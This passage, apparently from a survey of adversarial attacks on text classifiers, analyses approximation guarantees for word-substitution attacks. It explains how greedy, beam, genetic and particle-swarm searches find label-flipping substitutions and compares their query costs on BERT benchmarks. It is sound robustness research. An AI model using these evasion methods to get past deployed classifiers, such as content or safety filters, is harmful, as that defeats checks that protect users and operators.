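Liu and colleagues compare their factors with an earlier bound for submodular scores that need not be monotone. With one substitute allowed per position, that bound is (1/α)(1 − e^(−α/n)), where α limits how fast the score can change. It resembles the total-curvature formula for greedy search, but the n in the exponent makes it much weaker. For n = 20 and α = 1, it guarantees only 4.9% of the optimum. The bound is below 1/n for any positive α. The best single substitution achieves at least 1/n of the optimum, because the combined gain from several substitutions under a submodular score is never larger than the sum of their separate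 gains. An attacker can find that substitution with 201 queries.

### Why forbidden sets cannot simply score zero

The proof uses f(S ∪ O) and f(V), although these sets usually contain several substitutes for one word, which is forbidden. Liu and colleagues give forbidden sets a score of zero. Whenever some word has more than two substitutes, V \ S is forbidden, so f(V \ S) is zero and they obtain the factor of 1/2.

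This convention breaks the submodularity that the factor requires. In the earlier example "I love this movie", adding "favor" to {like} creates a forbidden set, so the score falls from f({like}) to zero. Adding "favor" to {like, film, picture} changes nothing, because that set is already forbidden: "film" and "picture" both replace "movie". Diminishing returns would require the first change to be at least as large as the second, so f({like}) would have to be zero. The same argument applies to every other text in the example, including the original. The same conclusion holds for any sentence in which one word has three substitutes. The factor of 1/2, as Liu and colleagues state it, therefore applies only to a score that is zero everywhere.

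Some scores, such as the earlier coverage scores, allow a better definition of f on forbidden sets. If the extended function is monotone and submodular, f(S ∪ O) is at least f(O), and step 1 alone proves a factor of 1/2, the same guarantee as for ordinary greedy search. Local search has no better guarantee in general, because the ratio of 0.31 to 0.60 in the stuck run above approaches 1/2 as cue Z becomes less valuable.

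If the score is not monotone, the factor of 1/2 can fail even with a well-behaved extension. Suppose a text has eleven words and a score of zero. Word 1 has one substitute that raises the score to 0.10 and keeps it there, whatever else changes. Each of the other ten words has one substitute that adds 0.09 if word 1 is unchanged. Every word also has two substitutes with no effect.

This score is submodular, and ignoring the useless substitutes extends it to all sets. Local search starts with word 1 because 0.10 is more than 0.09. No insertion, deletion or exchange then improves the score, even if the exchange is between positions, so the search returns 0.10, although changing the other ten words would give 0.90. If the useless substitutes did not exist, V \ S would be those ten changes, and the final check would find them. The factor of 1/3 therefore holds when every word has one substitute,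 but in the usual setting V \ S is not a text that the attacker can send.

### The submodularity index

For scores that are not submodular, Liu and colleagues measure the largest violation. For a set A and further changes T, they subtract the joint gain of T from the sum of its separate gains. The *submodularity index* λ(L, r) is the smallest value of

Σ [f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A)] − [f(A ∪ T) − f(A)],

where the sum runs over x in T, A is any subset of L, and T contains at most r changes outside A. The index is never positive, because the difference is zero when T has only one element. It is zero for every submodular function and negative if some changes gain more together than separately.

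Their Theorem 1 states that every local optimum S satisfies

2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(O) + max{ξ · λ(V, 2), δ · λ(V, 2) + λ(S, |O \ S|)}.

The coefficient ξ counts how often the proof has to correct for a pair of changes:

ξ = C(|S \ O|, 2) + C(|O \ S|, 2) + |V \ (S ∪ O)| · |S| + |O \ S| · |S ∩ O|.

To get δ, replace the second term of ξ with |O \ S|.

Suppose V has 200 substitutes, and S and O have four changes each, with none in common. Then ξ is 6 + 6 + 192 · 4 + 0 = 780, and δ is 778. An index of −0.001 subtracts about 0.78 from the right side. If the worst case scores 0.90 and V \ S scores zero, S is guaranteed a score of only 0.06. An index of −0.0012 subtracts more than 0.90, so the bound no longer guarantees S a positive score.

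Violations much larger than this are common on the probability scale. In the earlier softmax example, each of the two changes gains 0.101 alone and the two together gain 0.482, so the index is at most −0.28. The bound is useless here, but the attack is still easy because the log-odds are additive.

Scoring forbidden sets as zero makes the theorem weaker still. Suppose the worst-case text O uses one of three substitutes for some word, and let T contain the other two. Adding either or both to O creates a forbidden set, which scores zero. The two separate gains and the joint gain are then all −f(O), so the index is at most −f(O). Once the search has changed a word, ξ and δ are both at least 1, so the right side of the bound is never positive and the theorem guarantees nothing for any classifier.

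Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a lower bound very close to 0.5 for one SST-2 sentence, after scoring every allowed text. If the worst case there changes a word with three or more substitutes, they must have left forbidden sets out of the index, although the proof requires them. When V \ S is forbidden, the theorem guarantees at most half the worst-case score, and therefore at most 0.5. With two labels, the attacker needs a score above 0.5, so even a bound of 0.5 would not ensure a changed label.

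Computing the index is as hard as the attack. Even if one ignores forbidden sets, the index is a minimum over pairs of changes in every possible context. For twenty words with ten substitutes each, one would have to score all 6.7 × 10²⁰ texts, which would already reveal the worst case. A random sample can find violations but can't rule out larger ones, so an index estimated this way may make the guarantee look better than it is.

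No method avoids this in general unless P = NP. The proof adapts the earlier 3SAT network by adding two words with one substitute each. Let y and z be 1 when the attacker changes the first and second of these words, and 0 otherwise, and let u again count the false clauses. The score is ReLU(y + z − 1 − u). If the clauses can't all be true at once, every text scores zero and the index is zero. If they can, then in a text that makes them all true, changing either extra word alone gains nothing while changing both gains 1, so the index is at most −1. A polynomial-time algorithm that could tell an index of 0 from one of −1 or less would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

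### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure violations of submodularity as a proportion. They study how to choose a few variables that together best predict another by linear regression. Their objective, R², is the share of the predicted variable's variance that the chosen variables explain. It is monotone but usually not submodular.

With an edit budget of m, the *submodularity ratio* γ is the smallest value of

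Σ [f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ T) − f(L)],

where L is any part of the greedy solution and T contains at most m further changes. The numerator adds up their separate gains, and the denominator is their joint gain. For a submodular function the ratio is at least 1. A ratio of 0.5 means that some changes gain twice as much together as the sum of their separate gains.

Only one step of the earlier greedy proof needs to change. The members of the optimal set may now gain up to 1/γ times the sum of their separate gains. The best next change therefore closes at least γ/m of the remaining distance to the optimum, instead of 1/m. After m steps, greedy search reaches at least

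1 − (1 − γ/m)^m ≥ 1 − e^(−γ)

of the optimum. Das and Kempe prove this for R², but the argument applies to any monotone score with a limit on the number of changes. The guarantee is about 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

In the softmax example, γ is 0.202/0.482, or 0.42, which guarantees 38% for two changes, while the index gives no guarantee. The ratio γ also does not depend on the scale of the score. It is 0.74 for the substitutions "get" and "cinema" in the BERT review, even though their effects are only a few millionths.

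The guarantee disappears when the ratio is zero. This happens when several changes help only together, as with the score that rises only after four particular substitutions. It also happens in the three-word counterexample to the convolutional theorem of Lei and colleagues. Once the attacker can change word 1, adding word 2 or word 3 alone gains nothing, but adding both gains 1.

The ratio has another limitation for text, because the factor 1 − e^(−γ) is proved for the case where the number of changes is the only constraint. When each position can take only one of several substitutes, the proof for greedy search also compares gains at different stages. The ratio compares separate and joint gains at a single stage, so it does not bound how a substitute's gain changes later.

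For R², Das and Kempe bound the submodularity ratio γ from below by an eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix. Computing this eigenvalue exactly is NP-hard, though they approximate it in some cases. In their experiments, γ was much larger than the eigenvalue and predicted greedy performance better. A neural text classifier has no such matrix, so a bound on its submodularity ratio has to come from some other property.

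### Smoothness does not bound the ratio for discrete changes

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020) tries to derive such a bound from the smoothness of the classifier. The paper defines g(S) as the highest score that any subset of the changes in S can reach. This makes g monotone, because the attacker can leave out changes that lower the score, but each greedy step has to test more subsets. Choosing four changes from 200 candidates can take 2,967 queries, compared with 741 for ordinary greedy search with ten substitutes per word.

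The smoothness condition treats each possible change as a variable equal to 0 or 1 and extends the classifier to values in between. The score at one input must then fall below the straight-line estimate made from another input by between μ/2 and M/2 times the squared distance between them. If μ is positive, the paper's Theorem 1 gives a submodularity ratio of at least μ/M.

A small constructed example contradicts this. Let the score be

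x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₁²) + (x₂ − x₂²).

It satisfies the condition with μ = 1 and M = 3, so by the theorem the ratio should be at least 1/3 and greedy search should reach at least 28% of the optimum. But the brackets are zero whenever x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, which leaves only x₁x₂. This term is 1 if the attacker makes both changes and 0 otherwise, so the true ratio is zero. If we add two other changes that gain 0.01 each and are curved enough to keep the same μ and M, greedy search with a budget of two picks them and ends with 0.02, although the optimum is 1.

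The theorem adapts a result from feature selection, where each chosen feature can have any real number as its weight. In that setting, raising x₁ to one half would gain 0.25, which greedy search could detect, but an attacker cannot replace half a word. Adding terms like x − x² makes the formula more concave without changing the score of any actual text, so we can't reliably infer anything about actual texts from concavity at fractional values.

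The bound for recurrent networks has a related problem. It covers tanh and sigmoid networks with any weights, but for tanh it grows with the number of changes. With ten changes and gradient entries of 0.1, it puts the ratio at 2.7 or more. But by definition, allowing more changes cannot raise the ratio, and the ratio is never above 1 when at least one change has a positive gain.

The experiments test attacks on intrusion logs and health records, not text. Greedy search succeeded in every case, with an average of 1.00 to 1.20 changes. When one change is enough, the first greedy step finds it by trying every candidate, whatever the submodularity ratio is. The experiments therefore hardly test the approximation guarantee, though they do show that these classifiers were easy to attack.

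The paper also proposes a faster search that tries only the candidates with the largest gradients. On health records, with a standard recurrent classifier and a confidence target of 0.5, it succeeded in 98% of cases within a minute. Greedy search over randomly chosen candidates succeeded in 10% to 25%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies greedy search to certification and describes it as efficient for any measurable classifier that meets a mild smoothness constraint. Such a result cannot give a useful approximation factor for every neural network unless P = NP, because the 3SAT network rules out even a factor of 1%. The strength of the result therefore depends on how much the constraint excludes. A follow-up, *AdvCat* (2022), uses the same forward greedy search to assess classifiers in cybersecurity.

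Bao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*, instead bound the *regret* of their attack. Regret measures how much a search loses by trying options before it knows which are best. A small regret gives an approximation factor for the worst-case text only if the options compared include that text.

### HydraText's multi-objective search

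With HydraText, Liu and colleagues aim simultaneously for a high attack score, few changed words and a meaning close to the original. They measure closeness in meaning by comparing a sentence encoder's numerical representations of the two texts.

One text *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both attack score and number of changes, and better on at least one. Similarity in meaning only breaks ties. HydraText keeps a population of texts in which no text is at least as good as another on both measures. The population therefore holds at most one text for each number of changes from 0 to n, or at most n + 1 texts.

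In each round, HydraText picks one of these texts at random and makes three new texts from it, one by a random insertion, one by a random deletion and one by a random exchange. It adds a new text to the population if no text there dominates it, and removes any text that the new one matches or beats on both main goals. Texts with fewer changes stay available as starting points even when their attack scores are lower, so the search can still find a successful attack with fewer changes after finding one with more.

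When the attacker sees only labels, HydraText uses the number of changed words as the attack score until the label changes. Two failed texts with the same number of changes tie on both main goals, and HydraText keeps the one closer in meaning to the original. The scores don't measure how close a failed text is to changing the label, so the search in effect makes random substitutions until one text succeeds.

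HydraText's search stops after T rounds, which take at most 3T queries, or earlier if it has tried every possible single move from its highest-scoring text. The experiments set T to 2,000, so the search could use at most 6,000 queries. If the search stops early, that text is guaranteed to be a local optimum of the attack score, but Liu and colleagues do not derive an approximation factor from this. The approximation factors for local search do not carry over either, because the score jumps to 1 when the label changes and so can violate submodularity.

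The greedy proof gives HydraText a limited guarantee if each word has one substitute and the classifier's underlying score is monotone and submodular. With twenty words, HydraText has at least a 1/21 chance of picking any particular text in its population, and then at least a 1/20 chance of making the best insertion. It therefore takes at most 420 rounds on average to match the progress of one greedy step. Reaching the four-change guarantee of 68.4% takes at most 1,680 rounds on average, or 5,040 queries, unless an attack succeeds earlier. Ordinary greedy search has the same guarantee after 75 queries.

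## How do greedy, beam, genetic and particle-swarm search work?

Most published attacks use one of a few standard searches, which differ mainly in how many partly altered texts they keep and whether they can undo a change. A sentence with eight versions is enough to show the differences.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "A charming, clever little film" as positive. The attacker may change "charming" to "cute", "clever" to "crafty" and "little" to "minor", in any combination. The invented scores below give the probability of the label "negative", and the attack succeeds if that probability exceeds 0.5.

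| Substitutes in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| cute | 0.30 |
| crafty | 0.10 |
| minor | 0.08 |
| cute, crafty | 0.35 |
| cute, minor | 0.32 |
| crafty, minor | 0.80 |
| cute, crafty, minor | 0.45 |

Substituting "crafty" or "minor" alone gives no gain, but using both brings the score to 0.80. "Cute" is a decoy because it gives the largest gain of any single change but spoils the effect of the other two.

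### Greedy search

Greedy search scores every substitute at every unchanged position, keeps the best text and repeats. Here it picks "cute" (0.30), then "crafty" (0.35), then "minor" (0.45), and has no words left to change. By then it has scored seven of the eight versions, but not the only one that succeeds.

Greedy search keeps only its current text. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, no search may change the same word twice, so greedy search cannot return to "charming". Local search, which may restore words, would restore "charming" in the final text and reach 0.80.

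In the pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues, greedy search moves to the best new text even if it scores no higher than the current one. If we remove "cute" from the list of substitutes, the search takes "crafty", which leaves the score at 0.10, and finds the successful text at the next step. A version that stops when no change raises the score would stop at the original sentence. Greedy search can therefore fail in a large search space and succeed in a smaller one inside it.

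### Beam search

Beam search keeps the b best texts at each step instead of one, where b is the *beam width*. To choose the next b texts, it scores every text that is one change away from any of the current ones. With b = 1, it is greedy search.

A beam width of two is enough in this example. After the first step, the beam holds "cute" (0.30) and "crafty" (0.10). The second step extends both, and adding "minor" to "crafty" gives 0.80. If the search never repeats a query, this takes seven queries, the same number as the failed greedy search.

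Beam search cannot undo a change within a text, but it can abandon that text and continue from another one in the beam. It misses the worst-case text when the substitutions leading to it rank too low early on. If "film" had a substitute that scored 0.12, a beam of width two would keep that text and drop the one with "crafty". In a twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word, a beam of width 200 keeps every text with one substitution, so it tests all 19,000 pairs. Testing every combination of four changes takes a width of 1,140,000, the number of texts with exactly three changes.

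A wider beam usually helps, but texts that score well early can push out the one that greedy search would have followed to a better result. The software library TextAttack uses a default width of eight.

### Greedy search with word importance ranking

Most of the computation in greedy search goes into rescoring all remaining positions after every change. Word importance ranking avoids this by ranking the positions once, on the unaltered text. The search then goes through them in that order and replaces each word with its best substitute until the label changes.

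The code of TextAttack offers four main ways to estimate how important a word is:

- Deletion removes the word and records the new score.
- The unknown-token method replaces the word with the marker that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary.
- Weighted saliency combines the unknown-token score with the score of the word's best substitute.
- The gradient method uses the size of the gradient with respect to the word's vector.

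Ranking words by deleting each one or replacing it with the unknown token takes one query per word. Neither method tests the substitutes, so a word can rank high even if none of its substitutes has any effect. The gradient method needs no ranking queries, but it requires access to the model's gradients. Roth and colleagues point out that a gradient's size, without its direction, cannot precisely predict the effect of a substitution.

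Weighted saliency takes the substitutes into account, but it requires scoring all nk of them before the search begins. TextAttack's code passes the unknown-token scores through a softmax and multiplies each word's result by its best substitute's score. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, one word's softmax weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. The substitutes' scores can differ by a much larger factor, so they often determine the order in which the search tries the words.

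In the example, weighted saliency ranks "charming" first because "cute" scores three times as high as any other single change. The search then fails in the same way as greedy search. Suppose instead that words are ranked by deletion, and that deleting "clever" gives a score of 0.40, deleting "little" gives 0.30 and deleting "charming" gives 0.25. The search then substitutes "crafty" first and "minor" second, and the attack succeeds after six queries. It succeeds by luck, because deletion scores contain no information about the pair "crafty" and "minor". It also succeeds only if the search accepts "crafty" even though that word does not raise the score, as the pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues does.

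The search stores its current text and the fixed order. It cannot undo a change, and it considers each position only once, so it cannot return to a substitute that becomes useful later.

### Gradient-guided greedy search

None of these searches changes two words in a single step. Lei and colleagues designed a search that does, for attackers with gradient access. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to each word's vector and pick the five words with the largest gradients.
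2. Score every combination of substitutes for those words, including the combinations that leave some of them as they are.
3. Keep the best combination, and repeat with new gradients until the score reaches 0.7 or the text has too many changes.

Each round is an exhaustive search over a small part of the text. For the film sentence, a single round tests all eight versions and so finds the worst case. If each round covered only two words, the first round would find it only if "clever" and "little" had the two largest gradients.

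The search keeps one text, but a later round may replace a changed word with a different substitute. It can restore the original word only if the list of substitutes includes that word. It gets stuck when changes that work only in combination are not in the same group of five.

With k substitutes per word, a round takes up to (k+1)⁵ queries. For k = 10, that is 161,051, while a round of greedy search on a twenty-word sentence takes at most 200. Yet Lei and colleagues report that their method took a fifth to a third as long as greedy search. This suggests that far fewer than the maximum of 15 substitutes per word passed their filters. With two per word, a round has only 243 combinations.

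They also attribute the method's higher success rate to random noise in the classifier's scores, which has little to do with interactions between words. The noise arose because their convolutional classifier ran with 5% dropout during the attack. It can hide the effect of one substitution, but the effect of five is easier to detect.

As printed, the algorithm checks the limit on changes only before each round, so with a limit of four words, it can make four changes in one round and five more in the next, for a total of nine.

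### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of altered texts and combines them. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to word substitution. The basic operation, *mutation*, picks a word at random, favoring words with more substitutes, and replaces it with the substitute that gives the highest score.

The algorithm makes 60 texts by mutating the original 60 times. It then runs for up to 20 generations:

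1. Score all texts, and stop if one of them succeeds.
2. Copy the best text into the next generation unchanged.
3. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores (*selection*).
4. Build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal probability (*crossover*).
5. Mutate the child.

In a variant that Roth and colleagues describe, crossover instead cuts both parents at one point and joins a piece of each.

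Crossover lets the algorithm undo changes. Suppose one parent contains "cute" and the other "crafty". The child may take both "charming" and "crafty" from the second parent, which removes the decoy. If mutation then changes "little" to "minor", the child scores 0.80.

If the starting population contains equal numbers of the three single-word changes, and mutation picks only unchanged words, each child has about an 11% chance of becoming the successful text. With 59 children, at least one almost certainly does. A sentence with only eight versions doesn't need a population of 60, because an attacker could check every version.

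A small change to the mutation rule can make success impossible. In TextAttack, a mutation counts only if it raises the score; otherwise the algorithm tries another position. In the original sentence, only substituting "cute" raises the score. If the same rule generates the starting population, every text in it contains "cute". Crossover cannot introduce "charming", because no parent has it, and the population can only ever contain the four versions with "cute".

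The algorithm stores its current population and copies the best text unchanged, so the best score never falls. It gets stuck when the texts become too similar, since crossover can only recombine words that some parent still has. Selection makes the texts similar sooner by favouring those with high scores, including ones that don't lead to better texts. A longer sentence with hundreds of substitutes has a more varied starting population than the example, and the search is less likely to lose every copy of an original word.

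Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with repeated mutation of a single text. The full algorithm succeeded on 97% of film reviews, against 52% for mutation alone, which supports using a population. But mutation alone is a weaker search than the greedy search described above, because it picks positions at random.

Genetic algorithms are still used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses one to search for misclassified texts that are similar to the original, with access only to the classifier's inputs and outputs.

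### Particle-swarm search

Particle-swarm optimisation comes from problems with continuous variables. Each candidate solution, or *particle*, has a position x and a velocity v. It also remembers its *personal best*, the best position it has visited, and all particles share the *global best*. At each step, the velocity changes in the direction of both:

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), x ← x + v

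Here p is the personal best and g the global best. The inertia weight ω determines how much of the old velocity remains, c₁ and c₂ are constants that set the strength of the pull, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers.

One cannot subtract "clever" from "crafty", so Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, redefined these quantities for text. A particle's position is a whole altered sentence. Its velocity has one number v_d for each word d, which determines the probability of changing that word:

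v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)], probability = 1/(1 + e^(−v_d))

The function I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ.

In each round, the particle may first move towards its personal best, copying each word from it with the probability given by the velocity. It may then move towards the global best in the same way. Over 20 rounds, the chance of the first move falls from 80% to 20% and the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the particles explore separately at first and gather later. Finally, the particle may mutate, with a probability of one minus twice the share of words already changed. This is 60% for a twenty-word text with four changes and zero for one with ten.

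The signs in the printed velocity formula appear to be reversed. Copying a word has an effect only where the particle differs from the best text, but the formula lowers the velocity at those positions, making copying less likely. With ω = 0.8 and a starting velocity of zero, a word that differs from both best texts gets a new velocity of −0.4 and a 40% chance of copying, while a word that already matches both gets a 60% chance.

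TextAttack's code has the opposite sign. However, a user reported on GitHub that the library also passed the two texts to the copying function in the wrong order, so the function started from the best text and copied in the particle's own words. If the report is right, the two reversals cancel out, and the particle still tends to keep its own words where they differ from the best text. The swarm is then only weakly attracted to its best texts, and more of its progress must come from mutation.

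In Zang and colleagues' version, each particle starts with one random substitution. About a third of the particles in the example would start with "crafty", and any of these succeeds if it next mutates "little" to "minor". TextAttack instead finds the best substitute at each position, then picks a position with probability proportional to its gain. Changes that do not raise the score get a probability of zero unless no change raises it. All 60 particles therefore start with "cute". The search fails because no personal or global best contains "charming", so the swarm cannot restore it.

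Copying from a best text can undo a change only if that text still has the original word. According to the *Particle Swarm Optimization* documentation for the software library Gradient-Free-Optimizers, a swarm that follows a single global best can also settle too early when the scores are misleading. The decoy in the film sentence is a small example of such scores.

*Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the same discrete scheme to search over another kind of substitute, words that readers have to trace back to the original by association.

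### Query costs

Yoo and colleagues state how fast the number of queries grows for each search. In the table, every position has k = 10 substitutes, the beam width is b = 8, and the population-based searches run for g = 20 iterations with a population of p = 60.

| Search | Growth of queries | n = 20 | n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | n·k | 200 | 1,500 |
| Greedy | n²·k | 4,000 | 225,000 |
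| Beam | b·n²·k | 32,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Genetic | g·p·k | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·n·k | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

Greedy search may score up to n²k substitutions, because it can take n steps and score up to nk substitutions at each. A mutation in the genetic algorithm scores the substitutes for only one word, so the number it scores does not depend on the length of the text. But the same 1,200 mutations are spread over more words in a longer text, averaging 60 per word in a 20-word sentence and eight per word in a 150-word text.

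Particle-swarm search has the extra factor of n because TextAttack's mutation step scores every substitute at every position to find the gains. The purely random substitution that Zang and colleagues describe would skip this scoring and need closer to a few queries per particle per round, or a few thousand in total, but its mutations would be less well chosen.

These formulas leave out constant factors and assume the search runs to the end. Without an edit budget, greedy search actually needs at most 2,101 queries for 20 words and 113,251 for 150, because fewer positions remain after each change. An edit budget reduces the number of queries much further.

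| Search with at most four changes | n = 20 | n = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 61 | 191 |
| Greedy | 741 | 5,941 |
| Beam (b = 8) | 4,521 | 37,021 |

With a fixed budget, the number of queries that greedy and beam search need grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Ranking by deletion uses 40 queries on substitutes at either length, plus 20 for the ranking in the shorter text and 150 in the longer one.

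Searches also stop as soon as they succeed. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, successful attacks took an average of 238 queries with ranking by deletion, 1,480 with greedy search, 8,257 with the genetic algorithm, 9,674 with beam search of width eight and 28,971 with particle-swarm search.

### Which searches have a guarantee?

Yoo and colleagues note that heuristic searches cannot guarantee an optimal solution. Some still have an approximation factor if the rise in score is monotone and submodular. For greedy search, that factor is 1 − 1/e with one substitute per position and 1/2 with several. The film sentence does not meet this condition.

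Beam search has the same factor of 1 − 1/e as greedy search when each position has one substitute. The greedy proof requires only that each step gain at least as much as the best single change to the current best text. Beam search meets this condition at any width because it tests all of those changes. The proof of the factor 1/2 is harder to extend to beam search because it follows one text through a series of best choices, and the best text in a beam may result from other choices.

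Word importance ranking also guarantees a factor of 1/2 if it may change every position, because the earlier proof compares the chosen substitute at each position with the optimal one and works for any order of positions. An edit budget removes this guarantee. If the four words that deletion ranks highest have substitutes with no effect, an attacker limited to four changes gains nothing, however much other substitutions could raise the score. When the score is additive and every position may change, the search finds the exact worst case, provided it leaves a word unchanged when none of its substitutes raises the score.

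Gradient-guided search finds the exact worst case when at most five positions have substitutes and the edit budget allows all of them to change. For longer texts, it has no general approximation factor, because the five largest gradients may belong to words with useless substitutes.

The genetic algorithm and particle-swarm search, in the form described here, have no approximation factor even for submodular scores, because a run of fixed length may never draw the necessary changes. More iterations help only if the mutation and crossover rules can still produce the right text. In the film sentence, TextAttack's rules prevent both searches from reaching the version with "crafty" and "minor" but not "cute", however long they run.

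## Which search wins under the same query budget?

Among the standard searches, word importance ranking usually has the highest success rate when the query budget is small. Greedy and beam search overtake it as the budget grows. Particle-swarm search does clearly better than the others only on long texts, where it needs tens of thousands of queries.

Many early comparisons could not show which search algorithm was better under the same query budget, because they changed the search space along with the algorithm and did not count queries. Yoo and colleagues give two examples. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by the effect of deleting them, with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The two attacks searched different spaces because TextFooler filtered altered texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic algorithm filtered them with a language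 model. Zhang and colleagues claimed that their sampling method beat the same genetic algorithm, but their attack had no constraints to preserve the meaning of the text. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the results Zhang and colleagues reported.

Ren et al. and Zang et al. kept the search space fixed but tested few alternative search methods. The number of queries can also differ greatly between methods. In a later benchmark by Yoo et al., the genetic algorithm used 27 times as many queries as deletion ranking on the same reviews.

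### A benchmark with fixed search spaces

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and on single sentences from film reviews (MR). They also attacked BERT on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested each of these five pairings of model and dataset with substitutes from word vectors, HowNet and WordNet in turn, making fifteen comparisons. Each comparison used 1,000 texts, or 500 for MR.

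Every substitute had to keep the original part of speech, and every altered text had to stay above a similarity threshold of 0.9. The genetic algorithm and particle-swarm search had a population of 60 and ran for up to 20 iterations. The original versions of both could combine two parents into a text that broke the constraints, so Yoo and colleagues added a check.

The first part of the benchmark had no query limit, and each search ran until it succeeded or reached its own stopping point. The results below are for BERT with substitutes from word vectors, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

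| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking in random order | 29.9% (61) | 17.6% (12) | 18.3% (5) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 17.0% (29) | 18.5% (22) |
| Ranking by weighted saliency | 35.3% (259) | 21.0% (41) | 19.8% (26) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 20.6% (35) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam (width 8) | 42.7% (5,546) | 21.8% (175) | 20.1% (18) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 21.8% (516) | 20.0% (78) |
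| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 21.8% (2,413) | 20.1% (1,248) |

On Yelp, greedy search has a success rate 5.8 percentage points higher than deletion ranking but uses about four times as many queries. Beam search adds another 3.2 points and uses seven times as many queries as greedy search. The genetic algorithm uses nearly as many queries as beam search and succeeds less often than greedy search. These query averages cover only successful attacks, so a search that also succeeds on harder texts has a higher average than it would on the easy texts alone.

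On the short MR texts, the better searches nearly tied. Beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle-swarm search each fooled BERT on 109 of the 500 sentences, and greedy search did so on 103. On SNLI, greedy search succeeded on only three fewer of the 1,000 texts than the best search.

The tie depends on the search space as well as the length of the text. With HowNet substitutes, deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% of the MR sentences, greedy search on 78.6% and particle-swarm search on 82.4%. A likely reason for deletion ranking's low rate is the similarity threshold, which works like an edit budget because each change uses up some of the permitted difference from the original. Deletion ranking can use up this budget on words whose substitutes barely change the score. Weighted saliency, which tests the substitutes before ordering the words, reached 73.6%.

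Beam search of width eight or particle-swarm search had the highest success rate in all fifteen comparisons, sometimes in a tie. Particle-swarm search averaged 1.2 points higher than beam search and used about six times as many queries, excluding one extreme case. Almost all of this advantage came from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the shorter texts. Beam search was 2.1 points ahead of greedy search and used about four times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one comparison, although it used more queries in eleven.

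### Success at a fixed number of queries

In the second part of the benchmark, Yoo and colleagues calculated how many texts each search had attacked successfully within a given query budget, up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods led at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and particle-swarm search lagged behind.

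The curves cross because greedy search starts more slowly than deletion ranking but can keep improving after deletion ranking has finished. In the twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word, 100 queries are enough for deletion ranking to order the words and replace seven of them, while greedy search is only halfway through testing single changes. After 221 queries, deletion ranking has tried every word and cannot use a larger budget. Greedy search has made just one change, but it can use the next 520 queries to make three more, each the best available at that point. The curves therefore cross once greedy search has had time to make several changes. The crossing comes later for beam search, whose second step alone takes 1,520 queries at width eight.

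Particle-swarm search needs even more queries. On Yelp, its successful attacks took 20,279 queries on average with word vectors and 62,346 with HowNet, so some of its successes in the unlimited comparison used more queries than the largest budget plotted on the curves.

Deletion and unknown-token ranking use one query per word before trying any substitutions, so random order and gradient ranking lead at the smallest budgets. At larger budgets, deletion and unknown-token ranking overtake random order, which shows that the order in which the search tries words matters.

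On SNLI, ranking the words first often uses more queries than it saves. With substitutes from word vectors, successful attacks took 22 queries with deletion ranking and seven with greedy search. Deletion ranking queries every word, including those without an allowed substitute, whereas greedy search queries only the allowed substitutes. When there are fewer substitutes than words, a complete greedy step takes fewer queries than the ranking.

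Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word importance ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. For long texts where the number of queries does not matter, they recommend beam or particle-swarm search.

### The number of words changed

A search can succeed more often by changing more of the text. To compare the amount of change fairly, Yoo and colleagues looked only at texts on which every search had succeeded. In attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews and substitutes from word vectors, beam search of width eight changed 3.2% of the words, greedy search 3.4%, the genetic algorithm 5.1%, particle-swarm search 6.6% and deletion ranking 6.9%. In a 150-word review, that is about five words for beam search and ten for particle-swarm search.

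Greedy and beam search change few words because they add one change per step and stop at the first success. Deletion ranking also adds changes one at a time, but many of those changes contribute little. Particle-swarm search can copy several substitutes at once from its best texts, and it has no step that removes unnecessary ones.

The extra changes make the texts less natural. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 20% higher than for the originals with beam search and 47% higher with particle-swarm search, using the early language model GPT-2. The benchmark had no explicit limit on edits. A tight limit would probably reduce the advantage of particle-swarm search on Yelp, because more of its successful texts would exceed it.

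### When almost any substitution works

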